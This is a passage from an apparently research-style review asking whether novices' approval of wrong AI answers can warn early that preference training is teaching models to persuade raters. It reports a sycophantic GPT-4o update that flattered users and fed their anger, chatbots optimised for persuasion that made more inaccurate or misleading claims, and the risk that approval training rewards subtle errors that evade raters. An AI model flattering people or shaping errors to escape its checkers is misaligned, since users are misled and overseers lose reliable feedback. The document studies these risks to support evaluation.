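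Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the average rise in belief to 4.6 points, while the model remained about as effective at arguing against the theories. Part of the drop came from conversations where the model ended up arguing against the theory it had been told to defend. The remaining effect came largely from accurate facts that gave a false impression. Raters would not catch that kind of error by checking each claim separately. They need to know what the answer has left out, and novices are the least likely to know that.

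More educated participants were only slightly harder to move (1.6 points per standard deviation of education), whereas those who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction (5.4 points). Frequent users of AI were harder to move. General education is only a rough stand-in for the ability to check answers. Still, researchers who compare rater groups should record how much each rater trusts AI, or they may mistake a difference in trust for a difference in expertise.

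These models followed instructions to persuade but had no special training for it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) added that training in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. The researchers trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open-source models, this made conversations 2.32 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

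The evidence suggests that this small loss of accuracy is a by-product of making more claims, not a sign that false claims persuade people better. The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, and models that made more claims got more of them wrong. For a given number of claims, having more false ones didn't make them more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its inaccurate claims increased by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive.

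If preference training works the same way, a model could produce more convincing errors just by learning that raters like detailed answers, without learning anything about deception. In three minutes, a rater can check a smaller share of an answer with 25 claims than of one with 5, so the false approval rate would rise even if each error were as easy to spot as before. Added detail would probably hurt novices more, because experts recognize many claims without looking them up. However, this study doesn't measure the gap directly, because political opinions have no reference answers and participants reported their own views instead of judging the chatbot's accuracy.

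Developers' ordinary training may have had a larger effect than the researchers' own method. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that they believed to be the same size. The later one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI doesn't disclose how the training differed, so training on human approval may or may not have been the reason.

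### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model too sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

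Before OpenAI released the update, a small number of users tried it and seemed to like it, and most of the company's automated tests looked good. Some of its expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

This is the closest example of the early-warning hypothesis in a real product. People who resembled those supplying the reward approved of the new model, while people with more expertise had doubts. The users' approval by itself looked like success, and only the disagreement with the experts suggested otherwise. A developer who wants an early warning from novices therefore has to pay for expert judgments or verified answers at the same time, and be willing to act on them even when the novices are happy.

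The case is weaker evidence about correctness. Agreeing with someone's anger isn't a factual error, and OpenAI published no approval or correctness rates for either group. The expert testers were specialists in how models should behave, not in the subjects users asked about. They were mainly concerned about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly identified the excessive agreement before release.

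## How the gap can open without learned persuasion, and how to tell

Novices may start approving more of a model's errors even when nothing in its training rewards convincing people. The errors that remain may be harder to notice, or novices and experts may want different things from an answer. Either could produce the warning pattern described in the early-warning hypothesis, so researchers who find it still have to work out its cause.

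### Better models lose their obvious errors first

Developers tend to fix the mistakes that anyone can see, because users complain about them and testers find them quickly. The remaining errors are therefore subtler on average. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked scientists to check AI answers about their own papers, five of the ten raised concerns about plausible but wrong statements that would mislead a non-expert. Some errors came from the model confusing technical concepts, which readers can't notice unless they know the concepts.

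Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, 20 contain obvious errors and 20 contain subtle ones. Novices approve 10% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones, while experts approve 2% and 20%. The next release makes fewer errors of both kinds, and raters approve each kind at the same rates as before.

| | First release | Next release |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 20 | 5 |
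| Subtle errors | 20 | 15 |
| Errors that novices approve | 18 | 12.5 |
| Novices' false approval rate | 45% | 62.5% |
| Errors that experts approve | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Experts' false approval rate | 11% | 15.5% |

The novices' false approval rate rises by 17.5 points and the experts' by 4.5, though no single error has become more convincing. The difference in differences is 13 points, in the direction the hypothesis predicts. On the z scale, the novices' rate still rises about twice as much as the experts' (0.44 against 0.21). Both rates grow by roughly 40% of their starting value. More polished prose could produce the same proportional rise in both groups, so comparing the groups can't separate the effect of polish from that of a change in the errors.

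In this example, the new release is clearly better for novices, who approve fewer errors in total. If they also approve every correct answer, their approval–correctness gap shrinks from 18 points to 12.5, and the share of approved answers that are wrong falls from 23% to 14%. A study that reported only the false approval rate would make this release look more dangerous than the last.

The gap widens only if raters miss more errors in total or reject fewer correct answers. Harder questions can widen it without any change in the model's honesty or style. If people asked the new release questions on which it made 5 obvious errors and 35 subtle ones per 100 answers, novices would approve 28.5 errors instead of 18.

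Researchers can correct for a changing mix by calculating the false approval rate for each kind of error and weighting the kinds equally in both releases. In the example, this gives the novices 45% both times, which is the right answer. The correction works only if a separate panel sorts the errors. If "subtle" means that novices missed the error, novices approve 100% of subtle errors by definition, and the calculation could never detect an error becoming more convincing. Two categories may also be too few, because errors within the subtle category can become subtler.

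### Machine translation as a historical case

Machine translation provides a real case in which non-experts could no longer see a difference that professionals still could. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated news as well as people did. It counted machine and human translations as equal if human raters' scores for them did not differ significantly. Groups of 15 bilingual crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, saw a Chinese sentence with an English translation and rated how accurately it conveyed the meaning on a slider from 0 to 100. The best version of the system averaged 69.0, and a professional human translation averaged 68.5.

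Later that year, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, had two professional translators and three non-experts rank the same human and machine translations, along with output from Google Translate. The non-experts were bilingual language technology researchers whose native language was Chinese. They were familiar with machine translation but had no training as translators. The raters saw each sentence with its neighbours. The study compared the groups on 299 sentences from news stories originally written in Chinese. A statistical method turned the rankings into scores, where higher is better.

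| | Professionals | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft system | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google Translate | −3.46 | −2.27 |
| Agreement within the group (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Professionals rated the human translation significantly higher than the Microsoft system's, but non-experts did not. Both groups put Google Translate far behind. Expertise therefore affected the verdict on the stronger system much more than the verdict on the weaker one, as expected under the changing-mix explanation.

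Random disagreement could also bring the non-experts' scores closer together, since they agreed with one another less than the professionals did. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the distances didn't shrink equally. The distance between the two machine systems was 31% smaller for non-experts than for professionals, while the distance between the human translation and the Microsoft system was 63% smaller. With only five raters, though, one unusual rater could have changed these figures considerably.

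*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) combined this comparison with further experiments. A bilingual co-author marked errors in 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them. The Microsoft translation had at least one error in 118 sentences and the human translation in 81. The machine got the word order wrong in 17 sentences, against 1 for the human translator. This is only one person's count, but it is separate from the raters' scores and supports the professionals' verdict.

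In the same work, four professionals judged which translation was more accurate, sometimes from single sentences and sometimes from whole articles. With single sentences, they chose the machine 49.5% of the time and the human translator 41.4%, which is not a significant difference. With whole articles, they chose the human translator 52% of the time and the machine 37%, a significant difference. In one article, the machine called an event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" and, a sentence later, the "Python Cultural Festival". Either name could seem correct by itself, especially to a reader who doesn't see the Chinese. So the crowd workers in 2018 may have missed the difference partly because they saw isolated sentences, and professionals in their place might have missed it too.

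In a larger study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers and professional translators both saw the surrounding text and scored translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. Each English text had ten German translations and each Chinese text had ten English ones, including several by people. For German, the two groups nearly agreed about the best human translation (5.31 from the crowd and 5.16 from professionals) but were more than a point apart on the best machine translation (5.11 and 3.95). For Chinese, the crowd gave its highest score to a machine system that professionals ranked seventh. Professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs.

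Other professionals then marked individual errors, and the ranking based on those errors largely matched the first professionals' scores. Crowd workers had judged the Chinese-to-English systems for that year's translation contest, and the resulting official ranking was negatively correlated with the ranking by marked errors. The crowd workers compared each output with a human translation and didn't see the Chinese, so they differed from the professionals in method as well as expertise.

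The crowd underrated good work as well as overrating the machines. For German, Freitag and colleagues included a translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could while keeping the meaning. Professionals rated it above all the machines, but the crowd put it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check, which would explain the low ranking.

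How the systems learned matters for the early-warning hypothesis. Hassan and colleagues combined several models, which learned from at least 18 million pairs of Chinese and English sentences, plus pairs the researchers made by machine-translating ordinary English text into Chinese. Some of the models also learned from another 35 or 50 million pairs, selected from sources such as United Nations documents, film subtitles and web pages. One stage used a reward, but a computer calculated it from how well a second model could reconstruct the Chinese original from the English. The training they describe didn't use anyone's approval, so the system had no incentive to impress raters. It learned to write fluent English by imitation, and it wrote fluently even when it was wrong.

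This is good evidence that non-experts can overlook the weaknesses of a model that nobody has trained to please them. It is weaker evidence of a gap between approval and correctness, because the raters ranked or scored translations rather than judging them right or wrong. Nor did anyone use the same raters to follow one system through several releases. The professionals' advantage may also change, since *REBEAL* (2026) reports that human reference translations are no longer the best available. A new study would need a panel that marks errors in every translation, including the human ones.

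### When the groups want different things

Two groups of raters can also disagree about an answer without either group overlooking anything. A patient may prefer a short explanation that leaves out a rare exception, while a doctor rejects it for leaving the exception out. If a newer model writes more of these short explanations, approval rises among patients but not among doctors.

Fiction shows this most clearly because readers judge it largely by taste. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had writers and AI models produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The writers came from master's programmes in creative writing and also served as the 28 expert readers, though none judged their own work. Another 516 readers were college-educated members of the public. Each reader chose the better of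 two unlabelled passages with the same content, one by a human and one by an AI.

The researchers first gave three AI models the same instructions and sample passages that the writers received. They then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by continuing its training on the complete works of 30 of the authors, separately for each author. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The figures for prompting are calculated from the published odds ratios.

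| | Prompting only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, experts | 27% | 58% |
| Better writing, general readers | 57% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, experts | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style, general readers | 51% | 80% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports results by majority vote, with three experts or five of 131 lay readers judging each pair. With prompting alone, experts preferred the human writing for quality in 82.7% of pairs and lay readers in 44.0%. After fine-tuning, experts preferred the AI writing in 62.2% and lay readers in 68.9%. The experts' preference looks stronger here than in the table partly because a majority vote exaggerates a preference that most individuals share. Both papers involve 28 expert writers and the same 50 authors, and report matching levels of expert agreement, so they probably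 use the same expert ratings. They shouldn't count as two independent results.

This is the order the early-warning hypothesis predicts. Lay readers already accepted or preferred the AI's writing when experts still rejected it, and the experts came to favour it later. But good prose has no reference answer, so nobody can say that the lay readers were approving errors. Perhaps they recognised decent writing before the experts would admit it, or had lower standards. Also, the fine-tuning that changed the experts' verdict rewarded the model for imitating books, not for gaining anyone's approval.

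The two groups gave different reasons. Lay readers praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, 126 words on average against 79, and discussed the narrator's point of view, imagery and sentence structure. One lay reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences. Experts also judged passages more harshly when an automatic detector recognised them as AI writing, partly because of their clichés, while lay readers did not. Fine-tuning cut the share of AI passages that the detector caught from 97% to 3%.

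These reasons suggest two standards, but the lay readers hardly agreed among themselves. Their agreement about the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many lay readers may have had no firm standard. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) makes a better case for a real difference in taste. It statistically models the preferences of each of 101 readers from five earlier studies, using 17 measurable features of the stories. The readers fell into two clusters. The mostly lay cluster gave more weight to readability and varied vocabulary, and the mostly expert cluster to themes, rhetoric and the emotional course of the story. However, each study used only one kind of reader, so differences between the studies' stories could explain part of the split.

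Preference training may have shaped the style that lay readers liked. GPT-4o went through preference training before anyone fine-tuned it on books, and Marco and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training lowered a measure of linguistic originality by about 30%. If non-experts supplied many of the ratings, the model could have learned a smooth, conventional style because they approved of it. That would be an effect of training on approval, but it would not be deception, and in fiction such a style is not an error.

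Readers' beliefs about the source can add to the difference. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) compares professional and AI translations of 15 recent novels. Readers often preferred whichever version they believed was human. Hiding the model's name doesn't stop raters from guessing, and experts who recognise a model's style may mark it down for that. It would be sensible to ask raters to guess the source after they give their verdicts.

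With factual answers, researchers can find out fairly easily whether a novice missed an error or didn't mind it, by pointing the error out and asking for a second verdict. A novice who withdraws approval had probably missed it, while one who still approves is using a different standard. Some people will change their verdict only because the question implies that they should, so researchers should also point out harmless features of correct answers and count how many verdicts change.

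### What each explanation predicts

Four further tests can help distinguish learned persuasion from a changing mix of errors and from different values. The table shows the result to expect from each test if only one of these explanations applies.

| Test | Learned persuasion | Changing mix of errors | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the same error into each release's prose | Raters approve it more often in the newer prose | No change | Approval changes about as much for the correct version |
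| Rewrite all answers in one neutral style | The rise in false approvals shrinks, if wording caused it | The rise remains | Groups agree more about correct and wrong answers alike |
| Compare a model before and after preference training | Its errors become more convincing, even at equal subtlety | Training on correctness has a similar effect | Approval of correct answers shifts too |
| Change who supplies the reward | Errors become most convincing to the group that supplied it | The supplier matters little once correctness is equal | Each group likes all the answers of the model it trained |

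Real releases may combine all three causes. The tests are still worth running because each holds constant something that can vary in ordinary comparisons between releases.

### Planting the same error in both releases

Researchers choose questions that both releases answer correctly. They then insert the same false statement, such as a dose ten times too high, into both answers and adjust the nearby sentences so that neither answer contradicts itself. Each rater sees only one version of an answer. Because both answers contain the same error, a higher false approval rate for the newer release can't come from a change in the errors.

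The researchers also need ratings of the answers without the planted error. Suppose novices approve the error 50% of the time in the old prose and 65% in the new. If they approve the correct version 85% of the time in both, the new prose has made the error harder to tell from the truth. If their approval of the correct version rises to 92%, their sensitivity hasn't changed, and the new prose has made them more willing to approve any answer. That prose may sound more assured, or novices may like it more.

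In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors to test whether people notice when an AI system is wrong. The system, EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten qualities, then looked at the system's scores and explanations and said how far they agreed. The researchers had secretly changed some of the system's scores by at least two points. They told participants that the system could be wrong, but not that scores had been changed.

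After the researchers discarded unclear cases, 26 planted errors remained. Participants disagreed with 44% of them and with 10% of the scores that were about right.

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Score too high | 51% |
| Score too low | 40% |
| Two points off | 29% |
| Three points off | 41% |
| Four points off | 55% |

If every response except disagreement counts as approval, these experts had a false approval rate of 56% and a true approval rate of 90%, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1, close to that of the invented novices in the earlier example. They also rarely acted on their doubts. Participants revised their own scores 21% of the time after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a score that was about right.

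Raters caught larger errors more often, which shows why planted errors are useful. Researchers can set the size of each error in advance and find the size below which each rater group stops noticing errors. EduPanel only illustrates the method, because its errors were in scores rather than written answers, and it had no novices and no second release to compare.

One video in the experiment, on cell division, also contained a real, unplanted mistake. It placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase, and all 12 participants initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Dong and colleagues deliberately planted no errors that required knowledge from outside the video, so their catch rates are weak evidence of how often people catch mistakes of this kind. A study of novices and experts would need to include such mistakes.

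Writing such errors by hand takes a lot of expert time. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes using a language model to introduce factual errors at several levels of severity. Experts compared 80 of these altered answers with ones that another expert had altered, without knowing which were which. The model's versions were worse by no more than a small margin set in advance, although the experts agreed poorly with one another. This method could make it practical to plant errors in large numbers, provided a person checks that each altered answer is wrong.

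The main weakness of the test is that the planted error doesn't come from the model. A model that has learned to persuade may build a whole argument around a false claim, invent evidence for it, or make mistakes mainly where people can't check. An inserted sentence captures none of this and may stand out more in a well-argued answer. If raters catch the planted error equally often in both releases, researchers can conclude that the newer release's general style doesn't make errors harder to catch, but the model's own errors may still have become more convincing. If raters catch it less often in the newer release, the prose does make errors harder to catch, but the test doesn't show whether that prose came from preference training or from imitating better writing.

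### Rewriting every answer in one style

The reverse approach keeps each model's own errors and removes its style. An editor or another AI model rewrites all the answers from both releases in the same plain prose, with similar length and layout, and keeps every claim. One group of raters judges the rewritten answers and another judges the originals. If novices' false approval rate rises by 18 points between releases for the originals and by 4 for the rewritten answers, style accounts for most of the rise. The public ranking site Arena tries something similar when it statistically adjusts its rankings for length and formatting.

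The fiction experiments come close to this test, since the human and AI passages in each pair had the same content. Experts chose the AI's version 27% of the time at first and 58% once the AI wrote differently. Style alone can evidently change experts' verdicts greatly, at least where style is much of what they are judging.

Rewriting can easily change the content too. Läubli and colleagues ordered a second human translation and had it edited heavily for fluency. Part of the meaning was missing from 62 of its 150 sentences, compared with 22 in the first human translation and 34 in the machine translation. The researchers attribute the losses to the editing. A rewritten answer may therefore lose the error under study or gain a new one, so the reference panel has to recheck every rewritten answer and drop those whose content has changed.

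Even a perfect rewrite preserves some kinds of persuasion, such as a misleading choice of true facts or invented evidence. If the rise disappears, researchers have good reason to blame the wording. If it remains, the errors may have become subtler, or the model may have learned to argue better for its mistakes. Sorting the remaining errors by type, especially to identify fabricated support, would help distinguish between these explanations.

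### Comparing one model before and after preference training

Successive public releases differ in training data, size and tools, among other things. Developers can avoid most of these differences by comparing saved copies of one model, called checkpoints, from before and after preference training. The earlier copy should already be able to answer questions and follow instructions, because otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of raters' approval with the effect of learning to hold a conversation.

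Even if researchers look only at questions that both copies get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, one copy's errors may be subtler than the other's, so the panel still has to classify them. In that study, a detector that examined the model's internal activity failed to pick out the misleading answers, so researchers still need human raters.

Training a third copy on verified correctness makes the comparison much more informative. If its errors become as convincing as those of the approval-trained copy, the likely cause is that training removed the obvious errors. If only the approval-trained copy's errors become more convincing, the approval reward is the better explanation. It also helps to save several checkpoints during training. A rise in false approvals while correctness is rising could come from either cause, but a rise that continues after correctness has levelled off is harder to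 attribute to the model getting better.

Preference training can itself change the mix of errors. In the example at the start of this section, turning an obvious error into a subtle one raises the chance of a novice's approval from 10% to 80%. Turning the subtle error into a correct answer adds only another 10 points if novices approve 90% of correct answers. Training on novices' approval therefore strongly rewards a model for replacing obvious errors with subtle ones, but adds little reward for replacing subtle errors with correct answers. If the model shifts to subtle errors without becoming more correct, the shift counts as learned persuasion under the definition used here, even though each kind of error is as convincing as before. Correcting for the mix would then hide the effect researchers are looking for, so they should report the results with and without the correction.

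### Changing who supplies the reward

Turning an obvious error into a subtle one raises experts' approval from 2% to 20%. Turning the subtle error into a correct answer raises it much more, from 20% to 90%, if experts too approve 90% of correct answers. A model trained on experts' approval should therefore end up with fewer subtle errors than one trained on novices' approval. But if models simply lose their obvious errors first as they improve, the choice of raters should matter much less.

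To test for learned persuasion, researchers would train four copies of the same model, one each on the approval of novices, intermediates and experts, and one on verified correctness. All three groups would then judge answers from all four copies. The clearest sign of learned persuasion would be that a group approves more wrong answers from the copy trained on its approval than from the others, when the copies are equally accurate. If the group's approval of correct answers rises by a similar amount, the copy may only have learned the style that group likes.

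The amount and quality of the ratings also have to match across groups. Expert ratings cost more, so a study might collect 20,000 from novices and 2,000 from experts. The reward model built from the smaller set would then predict its raters' judgments less accurately, and the difference between the trained copies could come from that rather than from expertise. The simplest solution is to use the same outputs and the same number of ratings for every group, though this limits the experiment to the number of expert ratings the researchers can afford.

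The result can still be unclear if the same mistakes fool both groups, because a copy that learns to fool experts may fool novices at least as often. If novices approve more errors from both copies, researchers can't infer that the novices' approval was the cause. They would need to look separately at errors that mostly fool one group, but errors that fool experts and not novices may be too rare to study.

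## What comparisons across model releases show so far

Testing properly for learned persuasion requires several trained copies of one model, which few people outside AI companies can produce. Public rankings are easier to get and cover hundreds of models released over several years. Some now separate expert questions from ordinary ones or check the models' facts. No ranking directly measures the gap between approval and correctness, but together they give some idea of whether it is growing.

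### How Arena turns votes into scores

The best-known ranking is Arena (formerly LMArena). A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer, a tie or "both bad". The site then reveals the models' names. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 135,634 votes from 2025 and found that users picked a winner in 72.5% of them.

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, a standard way of turning the results of paired contests into a ranking. Each AI model gets a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often users will prefer one to the other:

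P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

Here A and B are the two models' scores. The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and a 64% preference for the higher-scoring model when it leads by 100 points. Arena chooses the scores that best fit all the votes, so it can also compare models that no user has seen side by side.

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 50 points to every model's score would leave all the predictions unchanged. A score therefore doesn't show how often users approve of a model's answers. A model could top the ranking even if users thought most of its answers were bad, as long as they thought its rivals' answers were worse.

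Arena's default ranking also uses *style control*. Users tend to prefer long answers with headings and lists, so the statistical model estimates how many votes such features win regardless of which model wrote the answer, and bases each model's score on what remains. If a model has learned to win votes with length and formatting, style control removes part of the effect that researchers testing the early-warning hypothesis are looking for. It may not remove the effect of a confident tone or an invented statistic. It would be sensible to compare the scores with and without style control.

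The votes are noisy too. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there", and users still picked a winner in 79% of them. About 30% of prompts were about programming or AI, so Arena's general users include many software developers and don't represent novices well.

### What "expert advantage" measures

In December 2025, Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the general scores of 139 models with their scores on "expert" prompts, using style control for both. A model's *expert advantage* is its expert score minus its general score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a general score of 1460 and an expert score of 1545, an advantage of +85 and the highest of any model. Grok 4.1, from xAI, scored 1465 and 1440, an advantage of −25. According to the formula, users would choose each of these two about equally often in general, but would prefer Opus 65% of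 the time on expert prompts. The earlier Grok 4 had an advantage of +22, and versions of OpenAI's older GPT-4o ranged from −29 to −39.

Arena's "Expert" category is a selection of prompts, and the votes in it do not necessarily come from experts. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company selects these prompts for their depth of reasoning and specificity, and 5.5% of all prompts qualify. An Arena help page (2026) instead describes them as the work of expert contributors. The changelog is probably more accurate, because it matches how Arena builds its other categories. In *Chatbot Arena Categories*, Li, Chiang and colleagues explain that an AI model reads each prompt and decides whether it satisfies a checklist. For creative writing, this classifier found 97% of the prompts that a more careful AI labelling had marked as creative, but a third of the prompts it selected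 were not creative by that standard.

The expert ranking therefore selects questions, not the people who ask them. Someone who asks a detailed question about heart drugs may well be a cardiologist, but may also be a student pasting in an exam question. The same person can contribute to both rankings by asking different questions.

Users voting on expert prompts see different questions, and therefore different answers, from users voting on the rest, so this comparison doesn't show how novices, intermediates and experts would judge the same outputs. A model that is dull in conversation but excellent at hard mathematics would have a large expert advantage even if every user judged answers in the same way. This could explain why "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a median advantage of +15, compared with −9 for the others. There are also no reference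 answers, so a high expert score could come from correct answers or from errors that experts miss.

Some of the figures are also less certain than they look. Opus 4.5 joined the ranking only five days before the date of the data. If it had received 5,000 votes by then, about 275 would have been on expert prompts, and its expert score would have had a margin of error of around ±40 points. An error that large could explain why the thinking version of the same model had an advantage of only +52.

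### Professionals and other users on Showdown

Scale AI, which supplies training data, runs a rival ranking called SEAL Showdown that does sort the voters. Participants get free access to leading models for their own work, and the site occasionally asks them to compare two answers. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), the voters come from more than 100 countries and are unpaid.

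Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, used an AI model to assign each participant to one of 12 professions based on the latest job title on their résumé. They then tested whether a participant's profession helps predict how they vote, using about 108,000 votes. If profession made no difference, the test statistic would average about 209. It was 393, and 305 after they allowed for the topic of the prompt. Both are far beyond what chance would produce. Judging by the excess over 209, differences in topic explain roughly half of the effect.

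The rest could come from differences in judgment, or from professionals asking harder questions about the same topic, which they do. In Gu and colleagues' classification, 61% of medical professionals' prompts about medicine were highly difficult, as were 51% of legal professionals' prompts about law. Doctors and nurses asked about surgery and severe psychiatric disorders, while other people asked about exercise, tiredness and skin complaints.

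On 32,535 coding comparisons in Showdown, software engineers gave all four models in the Claude 4.5 family higher scores than people in other professions did. This agrees with Arena, where Anthropic's models also did unusually well on expert prompts. The agreement is useful because Showdown classifies raters by profession, while Arena classifies the prompts. But a data scientist counts as a non-expert in this comparison, everyone votes on answers to their own prompts, and nobody has checked which answers were correct. The Showdown results are therefore evidence that professionals prefer different models, but they don't show whether professionals are better at rejecting errors.

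### Checking the models' facts

In July 2026, Arena added a separate measure of correctness to its rankings. It extracted the individual claims from both answers in a random sample of comparisons and kept only those that someone could check on the web. For example, it would keep a claim that the US president is 82 years old but not a claim that the president is doing a good job. AI agents with search tools then estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena adjusted these estimates using a set of claims with verified answers. The answer with the higher average probability wins the comparison on factuality.

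Arena checked over two million claims this way. About 87% of those in the main text ranking were true. The company uses the results in a second Bradley–Terry calculation and combines the output with users' votes, giving factuality a weight of 25%. It also reports the results for other weights, from votes alone to factuality alone.

Users' preference scores have risen for nearly every company's models, but only OpenAI's leading models have become steadily more factual. Factuality improved in the Grok models after a setback and stayed about the same in Google's and Anthropic's models over the past year. Across all models, Arena found a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality and describes the two as largely independent.

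This pattern of rising approval and flat correctness fits the early-warning hypothesis, but preference can also rise for many good reasons. Newer models may write better code, follow instructions more closely or explain things more clearly, none of which makes their factual claims more accurate. Votes between two answers also can't show whether users approve more errors than before.

Arena's factuality scoring also favors answers that say less. An answer with one true claim beats one with nineteen true claims out of twenty. When only one of the two answers makes checkable claims, that answer loses if the claims are mostly false and at best ties if they are true. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes the checking as "very pedantic" and notes that a perfectly factual answer can be useless. A model that gives more detail because users like it could therefore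 gain votes but score lower on factuality, much like the persuasive chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

### Setting the two rankings side by side

The expert and factuality rankings have several models in common, which allows a rough comparison.

| | Expert advantage, December 2025 | Factuality, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 | Fell from +22 to −25 | Fell heavily |
| Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 Pro | Fell from between +14 and +40 to +9 | Gemini 2.5 is still Google's most factual series |
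| GPT-4o to the GPT-5 series | Rose from between −39 and −29 to above zero | Rose steadily across OpenAI's leading models |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +85, the highest of all | The most factual Opus until version 4.8, but Claude models fall or stay level as factuality counts for more |

Grok 4.1 fits the hypothesis best. General users liked it as much as they liked Opus 4.5, but it did worse than its predecessor on expert prompts and got more facts wrong. The July figures would have supported a December warning based on its lost advantage on expert prompts.

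Part of the fall comes from comparing different kinds of model. Grok 4 is a thinking model, while the version of Grok 4.1 that scored −25 answers directly, and direct answers generally do worse on expert prompts. The Grok 4.1 family as a whole averaged −8, which reduces the drop from 47 points to 30. Arena's figures also don't include how xAI trained either model, so even a real fall wouldn't show that training on approval caused it.

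The results for Google and OpenAI are consistent with Grok's, since expert advantage and factuality fell together at Google and rose together at OpenAI. Persuasion isn't needed to explain this pattern either, because a more capable model will tend to answer hard questions better and know more facts.

Anthropic's models do best on expert prompts, but they tended to lose ground when facts counted for more. If experts reward correctness and other users are easier to please, those models should have gained. Perhaps the expert votes depended on programming and long reasoning, which a check of individual claims hardly covers. A more worrying possibility is that experts were approving errors too.

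Some loss of ground is also expected for statistical reasons. When two measures are only weakly related, the models at the top of one will usually be closer to the middle of the other. If preference and factuality had a correlation of 0.3 and the same spread, a model 100 points above average on preference would typically be only 30 points above average on factuality, so its score would fall as factuality counted for more. Arena found that most of the top models did fall. The Anthropic result is therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it first appears.

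These are a few selected cases, measured seven months apart on different questions. A correlation between expert advantage and factuality across all the models would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one. The leaderboard history that Arena released in April 2026 contains scores by category, which can be used to calculate how each model's expert advantage changed. But it came out three months before the factuality ranking and contains no factuality scores. The July announcement plots models' scores at different factuality weights, so a researcher could probably match those scores to the leaderboard history by hand.

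Arena could run an even better test with data it already has, since about 130,000 of its text comparisons include both a user's vote and a factuality check. For each release, the company could measure how often users chose the less factual of two answers, separately for expert prompts and for the rest. If that share grew on ordinary prompts but not on expert ones, the result would be fairly close to the hypothesized pattern, although the two sets of questions would still differ.

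Any such series would also need corrections for changes in the ranking. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, which brought in longer and harder prompts. In these comparisons, users favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena now adjusts for both biases, but a researcher who didn't know about the change might mistake its effects for a change in the models.

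### What an early warning requires

An early warning has to come before experts are fooled, be right often enough for people to act on it, and leave them time to do so. Arena's expert-advantage analysis describes the ranking on a single date, so it can't show the order of events. In the fiction experiments, lay readers accepted AI writing before experts did, which is roughly the right order, but there were no correct answers to compare their approval against.

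The novices' false approval rate may give early warning even if it starts rising at the same time as the experts' rate, as long as it rises faster. Suppose the novices' rate climbs by 6 points with each release and the experts' by 1.5 points, and that a study can reliably detect a rise of 15 points. The study would detect the novices' rise at the third release and the experts' only at the tenth. The experts' rate would already have risen by 4.5 points by the third release, so the warning would come after the problem began but seven releases before testing experts alone could reveal it.

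Novices' approval of wrong answers can serve as an early warning only while it is low enough to rise noticeably. If they already approve 95% of a model's wrong answers, that rate can rise by at most five points, which is too little to serve as a warning however persuasive the model becomes. Intermediate raters may therefore become the better early-warning group as models improve.

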